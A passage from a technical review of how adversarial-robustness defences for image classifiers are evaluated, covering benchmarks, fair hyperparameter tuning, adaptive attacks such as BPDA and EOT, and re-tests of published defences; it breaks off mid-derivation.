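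Carlini inspected four of DeepSec's attacks and one of its defences, and found at least one significant flaw in each. These are a small part of the platform, and he presumably chose code he expected to be flawed, so the rest may be better. He accepted that the results could still be informative about how attacks transfer. But he advised against using DeepSec to evaluate defences until someone had checked all the remaining code, and noted that correct public versions of all five methods already existed for comparison. Three years later, *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) still used DeepSec to study whether larger networks are more robust.

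### Nine defences on a common network

Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They tested nine defences on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. All but a few of the defences used the same network architecture, and those few required a different one. They didn't combine any defence with adversarial training, so that a gain could only come from the defence itself.

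Their attacker can't see inside the defence. He trains a substitute network on the original training images, labelled with the defence's own answers, then attacks the substitute and submits the resulting images to the defence. The score for defence $i$ is

$$A_i = D_i - V,$$

where $D_i$ is its accuracy on the attacked images and $V$ is the undefended network's accuracy under the same kind of attack. Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 points.

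The significance of a 25-point gain depends on $V$. Mahmood and colleagues say that if the undefended network gets 40% right, a useful defence should add at least 25 points so that the attack fails more often than it works. If the network already gets 99% right, a defence can add at most one point. The study leaves out white-box attacks, which earlier work had covered for most of these defences, so a large gain here doesn't mean that a defence would work against an attacker with full access.

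When two defences share a network and have the same $V$, $V$ cancels out of the difference between their scores. Subtracting $V$ doesn't make scores comparable between papers that use different networks, because a defence's gain depends on the network it protects. In the static tests of Wu and colleagues, Hedge Defense added 6.5 points under AutoAttack on one adversarially trained network, 9.2 on another and 1.3 on the ordinary one. A gain quoted from one paper therefore can't simply be added to the undefended score in another.

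### What RobustBench can supply

*RobustBench* avoids several of DeepSec's problems by accepting fewer kinds of defence. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They count an image as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under every attack in AutoAttack, and they publish a lower score if someone finds a better attack. The $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and entries that used extra training data are marked. An older project, RobustML, collected authors' claims and outside tests without running any standard attack, and *RobustBench* notes that too few people sent in evaluations for it to stay comprehensive.

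In its 2021 form, the benchmark accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- They generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the input, since gradient attacks otherwise have nothing to follow.
- They always give the same answer for the same image. With a randomised defence an image can be right on one run and wrong on the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- They run no optimisation while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop can be very difficult or expensive, and each defence may need an attack of its own.

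AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a model that meets all three conditions. One entry scored 18.50%, but fell to 7.40% when the maintainers ran a single black-box attack, Square, from 30 random starts instead of one. The gradient-based attacks had done much worse than Square on that model, which was a sign that the original score was unreliable.

The restrictions exclude some defences that may be good, and *RobustBench* acknowledges this bias. The maintainers said they would relax the rules if reliable standard tests became available for the excluded types. A year later Croce and colleagues, two of whom had helped build the benchmark, still found that the most effective attack varied between test-time defences. The rules and rankings can change, so a leaderboard score needs an access date.

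The leaderboard's entries are complete networks with their own architectures and training data, so a higher rank can't be attributed to one idea. The 2021 leaderboards cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not MNIST. The re-attack, iGOS, Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer all search for a perturbation or mask for each image, which makes them ineligible for the leaderboard. For a comparison of rectifiers on CIFAR-10, the benchmark can supply adversarially trained baselines and a shared set of weights for running every method, but the rectifiers' own scores have to come from new experiments.

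## Giving both methods the same tuning effort

Every method has settings to choose, such as the length of training, the size of the noise or the point at which to stop blurring. Researchers usually try several values for their own method and keep the best. If they try only one value for the earlier method, the new method can score higher even when neither is better.

### How tuning alone produces a lead

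Suppose two defences are equally good, and the scores of their plausible settings follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a researcher tries $n$ settings of one defence and keeps the best score, but tries only one setting of the other, the first defence will lead by $3\,m_n$ points on average, where $m_n$ is the average largest value among $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

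| Settings tried | $m_n$ | Expected lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

Most of the lead comes from the first few tries, so even a little tuning of the earlier defence reduces it. If the earlier defence gets five tries and the new one gets 20, the expected lead falls from 5.6 points to 2.1.

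Part of such a lead is luck. Suppose that the true accuracies of the settings have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and that measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Together they give the 3 points, because $2.4^2 + 1.8^2 = 3^2$. On average, $2.4^2/3^2 = 64\%$ of the lead, or 3.6 points, would remain in a test on new images, and the other 2.0 would disappear. The remaining 3.6 points are a real improvement, but they come from the tuning, and we could only find that out by tuning the other defence as well.

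### Early stopping, weight decay and TRADES

TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training that balances errors on clean and attacked images, looked like a large advance on the original version with PGD. Its inventors reported 43.4% error on attacked CIFAR-10 images at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained the original version and tracked its error on attacked test images. The error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each training step), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, so keeping the earlier checkpoint lowered the error by 8.2 points.

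*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the public TRADES code already stopped one epoch after such a cut. When Rice and colleagues continued the training, the error of TRADES rose to 50.6%. TRADES is therefore ahead by 0.8 points if both methods train to the end, but by 8.0 points if only TRADES stops early.

With early stopping for both, the original version had slightly lower error. Under the attack that the TRADES team had used, its error was 42.3%, compared with 43.4% for TRADES. Under a somewhat stronger attack, the figures were 43.2% and 45.0%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains over ordinary adversarial training.

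They had picked the checkpoint by its error on the test images, which can improve the score by luck, so they measured the effect. On a smaller network, they held 1,000 images out of the training set and used those to pick the checkpoint. The test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The difference was probably small because neighbouring checkpoints are similar networks and all were tested on the same large set. Choosing settings on the test images could matter much more in a sample of 43 images, which seems to be the size behind an iGOS score, because each image changes the result by 2.3 percentage points.

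Pang and colleagues then found another difference that most papers had overlooked. They listed the settings of 21 versions of adversarial training, including weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero. Four versions set it to $1\times10^{-4}$, nine to $2\times10^{-4}$ and eight to $5\times10^{-4}$. On one wide ResNet, these three values gave 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%, so comparing clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

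They retrained TRADES on the same network with two of these values. The table shows its lead over ordinary adversarial training in points, calculated from their AutoAttack results:

| | Ordinary training, $2\times10^{-4}$ (48.72%) | Ordinary training, $5\times10^{-4}$ (52.19%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $2\times10^{-4}$ (50.94%) | +2.22 | −1.25 |
| TRADES, $5\times10^{-4}$ (53.83%) | +5.11 | +1.64 |

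TRADES leads by about 2 points when both methods get the same weight decay. It can lead by 5 points if it gets the better value, or trail by 1 if the other method does.

In the earlier result, Rice and colleagues trained with $5\times10^{-4}$, while the TRADES code used $2\times10^{-4}$, so their comparison matches the top right cell. The older method was better tuned, which probably explains why it came out ahead. These scores don't include variation between seeds, so the remaining lead of 1.64 points is weak evidence by itself. But *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also finds that TRADES beats classic adversarial training overall when researchers fine-tune pretrained networks. Early stopping seems to account for most, but not all, of the original gap.

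Giving both methods identical settings can still be unfair, because the best value for one may be bad for the other. Several activation functions did much worse at the usual weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, so Pang and colleagues had to reduce it to $5\times10^{-5}$ for those functions. The best time to stop training also varies. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the best checkpoint came at epoch 86 or 88 of 400 with ordinary training data, but at the end of training with 20 million generated images. Stopping every method at epoch 90 would disadvantage the one trained with generated images.

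### Retuned baselines in neighbouring fields

Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) re-ran six such methods in common code and searched over settings for each. The simplest, IBP, trains a network using intervals that bound the possible outputs of each layer. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the published certified accuracy (the share of test images with a proof of robustness) was 93.62% for the best newer methods and 93.10% for IBP. The new runs gave 93.95% and 93.80%, so the lead shrank from 0.52 percentage points to 0.15.

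On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP gained 3.1 points. The best newer method still led it by 8.4 points, down from 10.4 in the published figures, so most of that advance was real. Tuning was not the only cause of these changes, because Mao and colleagues also used the same verifier throughout and corrected some faulty code.

The undefended classifier needs proper training too, because papers measure a defence's benefit or harm against it. Research on backdoors has an example of poor training. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants by poisoning some of the training images, and a defence tries to remove it without reducing clean accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found that three of the 16 attacks in a benchmark called BackdoorBench came with an unsuitable training schedule. The schedule came from runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and the benchmark had shortened the runs to 100 epochs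 without moving the cuts in the learning rate. The first cut was set for epoch 100, so it never happened.

Xu and colleagues swapped this schedule for a normal one and ran three defences on networks that had no working backdoor to remove. With the recipe for the WaNet attack, the defences raised clean accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under the schedule without cuts and lowered it by 0.78 under the normal one. With the recipe for the BadNets attack, the corresponding figures were a gain of 2.08 points and a loss of 0.50. The defences were apparently completing training that the schedule without cuts had left unfinished. The defences' ranking within a single attack stays the same, since they all start from the same network, but any claim that a defence improves on the undefended network is unreliable.

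Xu and colleagues relate their study to audits by Musgrave and colleagues in metric learning, which trains networks to judge similarity, and by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues in recommender systems. In those audits, the weak baseline was a competing method with a poorer training recipe, and the performance gap closed once both methods used the same recipe.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) claims that tuning only the training settings can protect an ordinary classifier against black-box attacks better than leading defences, including adversarial training. If that holds up, a carefully tuned ordinary network belongs among the baselines in any comparison limited to such attacks.

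### One noise size for every attack

The noise vote in the January 2026 paper is a baseline that did get several tries. In their Experiment 2b, Morimoto and colleagues kept 25 copies per image because that number had worked best in RS&V, the text defence that they adapted, and they tabulated five noise sizes, each ten times the previous one. These are the CIFAR-10 scores under three of the attacks:

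| $L_2$ length of the noise | Typical change per pixel value, in brightness levels | FGSM | BIM | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.288 | 0.138 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.570 | 0.797 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 46 | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.149 |
| Re-attack with FGSM | | 0.992 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The best noise size could easily lie between two rows of the table. Under BIM, noise of 0.1 and 1 score almost the same and noise of 10 fails, which suggests a peak between 0.1 and 1. A parabola through these three scores, with noise size on a logarithmic scale, peaks at about 0.33 with a score of 0.87, which would be nearly 8 points better than the best score in the table. Under FGSM, the same calculation puts the peak near 1.1, with almost no improvement on 0.570. The true curves need not be parabolas, so only a finer grid would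 show where the peaks are. Still, both estimates are far below the re-attack's scores, so coarse tuning is unlikely to explain its whole lead on CIFAR-10.

The comparison is less certain on ImageNet. Under FGSM, the vote scored 0.761 with noise of 1 and 0.909 with noise of 10, the largest size tested, while the re-attack scored 0.926. The best noise size may lie between 1 and 10 or above 10, and the vote trails by only 1.7 points.

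The number of copies may also need tuning. If each noisy copy independently gets the right label with probability 0.55, and one particular wrong label otherwise, a vote over 25 copies is right about 69% of the time and a vote over 101 copies about 84%. If the probability were below one half, extra copies would make the vote less accurate. A researcher can therefore infer little about the best number of copies for noise from the best number for synonyms.

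The comparison would be fairer still if the vote excluded the image's current label and chose the most common of the others. The re-attack always changes the label, whereas the vote can return the same wrong one, and with very weak noise it presumably does so for most images. Both methods receive only images flagged as adversarial, so excluding the current label would give the vote the same information as the re-attack, with no extra effort.

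### How little tuning the re-attack needs

Morimoto and colleagues say their method needs almost no adjustment. To support this, they varied $\varepsilon$ in the FGSM re-attack from 0.001 to 10 on CIFAR-10. From 0.01 upwards, no score changed by more than 0.3 points under any of the seven attacks. At 0.001, success against LocalSearch dropped from 0.911 to 0.762, and success against DeepFool dropped from 1.000 to 0.981.

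The method is insensitive to $\varepsilon$ because it is only an upper limit, and the re-attack searches below it for the step each image needs. A limit of 0.001 per pixel value allows an $L_2$ length of at most $0.001\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.055$. Re-attacks on LocalSearch images averaged 0.035 in length at the default setting, so some of them probably needed more than 0.055. Images made with CW needed only 0.003 on average.

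The re-attack also has a setting for the number of steps, which Morimoto and colleagues fixed at 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one step of the published algorithm would have an $L_2$ length of 0.055, about twenty times the average length that CW images needed. Their code presumably searches more finely than the pseudocode, and anyone re-implementing the method would have to find out how.

It is possible to put a number on how much tuning a method needs. Sort the scores from $N$ settings as $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(N)}$. If someone tries $n$ of these settings at random and keeps the best, the expected score is

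$$E_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} s_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

For FGSM images on CIFAR-10, the five noise sizes give an expected score of 0.159 with one try, 0.286 with two and 0.570 with all five. The five values of $\varepsilon$ for the re-attack give 0.992 with one try and 0.993 with all five. The noise grid includes sizes that are obviously too small, which exaggerates the contrast, but the re-attack is clearly easier to set up. This is useful in practice because a defender does not know which attack produced an image and would have to choose one noise size for all attacks.

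All these results come from static attacks at default settings. For an image deep in the wrong region, no value of $\varepsilon$ can correct a bad direction, so the method may lose its advantage under stronger attacks designed against it.

### A tuning procedure

Recent papers on adversarial training handle tuning in different ways. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) reports tuning each model separately and uses 1,024 attacked validation images to select checkpoints. *SORA* (2026) states that many baselines received at least as much tuning time as the new method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) keeps the main TRADES parameter at its published value of 6 but uses a weight decay of $5\times10^{-4}$ instead of the original $2\times10^{-4}$. With the new weight decay, 6 may no longer be the best value.

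*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows an existing benchmark's protocol and quotes results for the earlier methods instead of re-running them. It claims 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 0.46 points above the strongest published method of its kind. If the scores of equally good settings varied with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the best of ten would beat a single try by 0.46 points on average. Tuning may not have produced the lead, but to judge a gap that small, readers need to know how many settings were tried for each method.

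The following steps give both methods a fair chance:

1. Fix the budget before starting, for example 20 settings per method. If one method needs hours of training for each trial and the other needs minutes, report results for equal numbers of trials and for equal computing time.

2. Write down the search ranges, and include the earlier method's published settings among its trials. A small budget needs narrow ranges, since *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) finds that good search ranges depend on the number of trials available. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range and give the other method the same number of extra trials.

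3. Reserve images for tuning. Ideally, hold 1,000 images out of the training set before training the classifier, because a network may behave differently on images it has already learned. With public weights trained on the full training set, split the test set instead, for instance into 2,000 images for tuning and 8,000 for the final test.

4. Use a cheaper attack for most of the tuning, then check the best few settings with a stronger one on the same tuning images. Pang and colleagues show why this check matters. When they used fewer attack steps early in training, clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell only from 53.58% to 53.22%. Under AutoAttack, however, accuracy fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

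5. Choose one setting per method for all attacks in the threat model. Picking the best noise size separately for each column of a table assumes that the defender knows which attack produced the image.

6. Freeze the settings and save a dated copy before running anything on the test images. If the method involves training, retrain it with new seeds and report all of those runs.

7. Publish every trial, including the failures, with its settings, score and computing time. Readers can then calculate $E_n$ for each method and see whether the ranking depends on the tuning budget.

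For the noise vote, 20 trials would be enough to test ten noise sizes between 0.1 and 5, each about one and a half times the previous one, with both 25 and 101 copies. The re-attack's 20 trials could vary the upper limit, the number of steps and the choice between FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. For iGOS, most of the trials should vary the stopping threshold, which Kao and colleagues did not report.

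## Attacking each defence on its own terms

Even with equal tuning, the choice of attack can decide a comparison. Running two defences on the same set of static images, as Morimoto and colleagues did with their re-attack and the noise vote, treats them alike but measures only how well each resists an attacker who ignores it.

Croce and colleagues ran both kinds of test on several defences that adapt to each input. The accuracies below are in per cent, at an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. All rows are for CIFAR-10 except the one marked CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

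| Defence | Base classifier alone | Defence, images made against the base classifier | Defence, attacked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense, network A | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Hedge Defense, network B | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
| Hedge Defense, network C | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.2 |
| AID-purifier | 49.3 | 56.0 | 43.8 |
| AID-purifier, CIFAR-100 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 18.2 |
| Contrastive purifier | 59.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 |

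With the static images, every defence seems to add between 3 and 9 points. When the attack takes the defence into account, the best result is a gain of 0.2 points and the worst is a loss of 5.5. The defences' ranking also changes. On static CIFAR-10 images, AID-purifier gains more than Hedge Defense on two of its three networks, but under direct attack it does worse on all three.

### One threat model, comparable effort

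A fair comparison uses the same threat model for both defences and a separate attack built for each. In a white-box test, the attacker must also know the weights of any auxiliary network a defence uses.

The attacks should also be about equally thorough, which is harder to arrange. It is better to continue each attack until more steps and restarts no longer lower the accuracy. Equal computing time is the wrong measure because it favours slow defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that a defence does not become more robust because each adversarial example takes ten seconds to make instead of one. Hedge Defense, for example, makes classification 46 times slower, so in the time needed for 100 gradient steps on the base classifier, an attacker could take only about two through the defended system.

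Human effort also matters, because someone has to find each defence's weak point. Other teams may have spent years attacking the earlier defence, while the new one has been attacked only by its inventors, which inflates its lead. One remedy is for the same person to spend similar time attacking each defence and log everything they try. Another is to have someone outside the team attack the new defence.

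### When gradients mislead the attacker

Most strong attacks follow a gradient, so they fail if a defence makes the gradient useless, even when adversarial examples are plentiful. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients. It has three common causes:

- A step such as rounding has no usable gradient.
- Random choices make the gradient differ on every run.
- A long chain of computations makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow enormously.

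Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels. The rounded value stays constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But the rounded value is always close to the original, so an attacker can use a slope of 1 instead, as if the defence left the pixel unchanged.

This is the idea behind backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write $g$ for the cleaning step and $f$ for the classifier. If $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the attacker treats $g$ as the identity when computing the gradient:

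$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

In each step, the attacker cleans the current image with the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image. The attacker approximates the defence only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that also using the approximation to classify the image made the attack much weaker against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

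For a defence that draws random numbers, one gradient reflects one draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over $k$ draws $t_1,\dots,t_k$ of the random transformation:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)) .$$

The right number of draws, $k$, depends on the defence. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 were enough for a network that randomly switches off neurons, while Croce and colleagues used 200 for a purifier that starts by adding noise.

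Including BPDA among the attacks doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, because its stand-in has to resemble the real step. BPDA can also weaken an attack when the real gradient is available. The original evaluation of that noise-based purifier approximated its whole cleaning loop by the identity and reported 69.71% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues computed the real gradient instead, accuracy fell to 33.7%.

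### Early purifiers and detectors

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The inventors of all nine had claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

Two of the seven defences try to make an attacked image more natural before classifying it. PixelDefend uses a generative model to look for a more probable image close to the input. Its inventors reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier. They considered an attack through the whole system impractical because the gradients would vanish and it would take too much computation. BPDA avoids that computation and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

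Defense-GAN replaces an MNIST image with a similar one from a generator network. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged, so they would still fool the classifier. The real version searches imperfectly for the nearest output and often changes the image, and an attack with BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. A better attack might succeed more often, so the remaining 55% is only an upper bound on Defense-GAN's robustness.

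MagNet had already failed when Carlini and Wagner re-tested it in 2017. Athalye and colleagues cite that work to show that attacking a smooth cleaning step often takes no special technique, because the attacker can compute gradients through the cleaner and the classifier together. The denoising autoencoder in the 2022 and 2026 rectification tables is MagNet's cleaning component. JPEG compression, another baseline in those tables, was among the input transformations that Athalye and colleagues broke on ImageNet. Both baselines were tested only on static images in those tables, so even their low scores may overstate their robustness.

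Direct attacks also changed the ranking of the ICLR defences. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues' attack cut this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

Researchers responded by including adaptive attacks in their own papers. About a third of defence papers did so in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques and usually simpler attacks than the defences' creators had tried.

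ME-Net randomly drops pixels and reconstructs the image. The original evaluation used BPDA with several random restarts but did not average the gradient over the random masks. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell from 35% to 15% with an ordinary classifier, and from 50% to 32% with an adversarially trained one. Without ME-Net, the same architecture exceeds 40% when adversarially trained.

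Another defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest score. The attack in the original paper raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but this doesn't change the answer if the true class's score rises equally. Tramèr and colleagues, who initially expected the defence to withstand attack, targeted each wrong class in turn with a loss that also lowered the competing scores. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%.

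The teams that proposed twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results, and the other team did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. The results show that a paper can include an adaptive attack and still greatly overstate a defence's robustness.

### Nine test-time defences

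Croce and colleagues' 2022 study is the closest published template for comparing rectifiers, because all nine of its defences perform extra computation on each input. The accuracies below are percentages on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which was tested at only 2/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and RayS is a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label.

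| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Base classifier alone | Inference time | Attack in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× | APGD on the base classifier |
| Closed-loop control | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× | APGD with BPDA |
| Hedge Defense | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× | APGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× | RayS |
| Self-supervised purifier | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× | APGD with BPDA at every cleaning step |
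| ATLD+ | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× | APGD |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× | APGD with BPDA |
| Contrastive purifier | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× | APGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Score-based purifier | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× | APGD with EOT |

Five of the base classifiers were already robust. None of them improved with the added defence, and four did worse. Some of these losses are small. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so SODEF's loss of 1.7 percentage points is 17 images. There is therefore stronger evidence that these defences fail to help than that they do harm.

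The other four defences did improve on their base classifiers, which had little or no robustness. The score-based purifier gained the most, from 0% to 33.7%, but it still scored below all five robust networks in the table, which run at ordinary speed.

Reported accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing among the defences. The score-based purifier had the second-highest reported accuracy but came sixth in the re-test. ATLD+, which adjusts each image until a trained discriminator scores it as more natural, fell from fourth to seventh.

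The anti-adversary layer had the highest reported accuracy. It makes the classifier more confident, which leaves little signal for attacks that use gradients or class scores. Against RayS, which uses neither, the defended classifier was exactly as weak as the base classifier. Static images, made with ordinary APGD against the base classifier, were the strongest test of this defence in the study and reduced both systems to 63.7% accuracy. An attacker who knows about a defence can ignore it, so an adaptive evaluation should always include the static attack.

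### What AutoAttack can settle

AutoAttack, the standard test used by *RobustBench*, runs versions of APGD and other attacks such as Square with no settings to tune. It suits ordinary deterministic classifiers, but a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence. Tramèr and colleagues, who attacked thirteen defences, argue that no automated tool will ever be enough. AutoAttack's developers had tried it on four of those defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to many detectors, because the attacker has to both fool the classifier and avoid detection.

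AutoAttack can also give misleading results when researchers save its images and reuse them. If an attack fails, or if the classifier was already wrong, the software returns the original image by default. Most of the images in a file made against a robust classifier are therefore clean, and testing a second system on them overstates its robustness. SODEF scored 60.9% on such a file, an apparent gain of 7 points over its base classifier. When Croce and colleagues also kept the perturbed images from failed attacks, SODEF's score fell to 52.2%. Those images had not fooled the base classifier, but many were probably close to its decision boundary, where a small change by the defence could cause an error.

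"Tested with AutoAttack" can mean that someone attacked the complete system, or that they reused adversarial images made against the base classifier. A table should make clear which.

### Combining attacks image by image

When an evaluation includes several attacks, an image should count as correct only if the system survives all of them, as in *RobustBench*. Let $A$ be the set of attacks, and let $r_a(x)$ be 1 if the system is right on image $x$ under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise. Athalye and colleagues recommend the first of these quantities:

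$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a\in A} r_a(x)\ \le\ \min_{a\in A}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x} r_a(x) .$$

The quantity on the right is the accuracy under the single most damaging attack. It assumes that the attacker must choose one attack for the whole test set. In this invented example with five images and three attacks, that assumption reverses the ranking:

| Image | New defence: PGD, Square, transfer | Survives all | Old defence: PGD, Square, transfer | Survives all |
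|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right, right | yes | right, right, right | yes |
| 2 | right, wrong, right | no | right, right, right | yes |
| 3 | right, wrong, wrong | no | right, wrong, wrong | no |
| 4 | wrong, right, right | no | wrong, wrong, right | no |
| 5 | wrong, right, wrong | no | wrong, wrong, wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 60%, 60%, 60% | 20% | 60%, 40%, 60% | 40% |

The new defence leads by 60% to 40% if we compare each defence's lowest average accuracy under any single attack. But the three attacks on the new defence succeed on different images, so an attacker who tries all three fails only on image 1. The old defence withstands all three attacks on two images.

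In practice the difference can be much smaller. For Hedge Defense on network A, the direct attack alone left 61.1% accuracy, and adding the static one lowered this to 61.0%. A weaker attack can still be worth including. When Croce and colleagues tested SODEF on a larger network, images transferred from the base classifier left 65.02% accuracy. AutoAttack alone was weaker, leaving 71.28% in the inventors' own test, but combining the two attacks image by image lowered accuracy to 64.20%.

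Attacks can be combined in this way only if they use the same images and fit the same threat model. If only one defence faced an attack with a larger budget, the comparison would be unfair again.

### Rankings that change with the attack

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues ran many attacks on eight CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of five of them, in per cent, under untargeted attacks at 8/255. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly changed images. "Transferred BIM" uses images made against a different network.

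| Classifier | Clean images | FGSM | BIM | Transferred BIM | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 92.6 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 94.1 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 71.4 | 9.7 |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 60.0 | 78.7 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 31.2 | 3.2 | 58.9 | 2.1 |

Adversarial training and the diversity ensemble tie under FGSM, but adversarial training leads by 36 points under BIM. If FGSM had been the only attack tested, the ensemble might have seemed the better defence because it is more accurate on clean images.

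The random self-ensemble averages predictions over noise injected into the network. It does nearly 18 points better than adversarial training under SPSA but 25 points worse under BIM. The noise probably disturbs SPSA's estimate of the gradient. This could be a real advantage against an attacker who can only submit images and see the scores, although that attacker could average over more queries. An attacker with access to the weights can avoid the problem by using BIM.

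The undefended network does as well as the adversarially trained one under transferred BIM, partly because its clean accuracy is higher. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robustness.

Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, and also against the number of attack steps or queries, because the ranking of two defences can change along either curve. If the attacks are strong, a change in ranking as the budget grows can reflect a real trade-off, with one defence better against small changes and the other against large ones. A change in ranking as the number of steps grows usually means that the attack was unfinished at the lower step counts, so a white-box comparison should use results from step counts high enough that the curves have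 flattened. Dong and colleagues count it in a defence's favour if an attack needs 100 steps to break it instead of 10. That is reasonable for attackers with a limited number of queries, but not for one who has the weights and plenty of time.

### An attacker who knows about the re-attack

No experiment in the January 2026 paper includes an attacker who knows about the re-attack. Even without one, the choice of attack has a large effect on the rectification rate. In the targeted tests of Experiment 1b, the rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.957 for the second-ranked label to 0.122 for the fifth. It also fell on the other datasets, to 0.299 on MNIST and 0.390 on ImageNet for the third-ranked label.

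The other four attacks on the fifth-ranked label were much easier to correct, with CIFAR-10 rates from 0.767 for JSMA to 0.877 for CW.

However, most of the FGSM images for lower-ranked labels are probably well outside the usual budget of 8/255, which allows each value to change by up to 8 brightness levels. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values, the average perturbation is about 5 levels for the second-ranked label, 28 for the third and 42 for the fifth. The paper sets no budget for these attacks, so its low rates do not show that the re-attack fails within 8/255.

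BIM reached the fifth-ranked label with an average $L_2$ length of 0.444, while a perturbation within the 8/255 budget can have a length of up to 1.74. Foolbox's minimal attacks therefore leave most of that length unused. An informed attacker might be able to use the rest to find a point from which the re-attack leads to another wrong label.

With $Z$ for the classifier's raw class scores and $y$ for the true label, the attacker could pick two wrong classes $a$ and $b$ and solve

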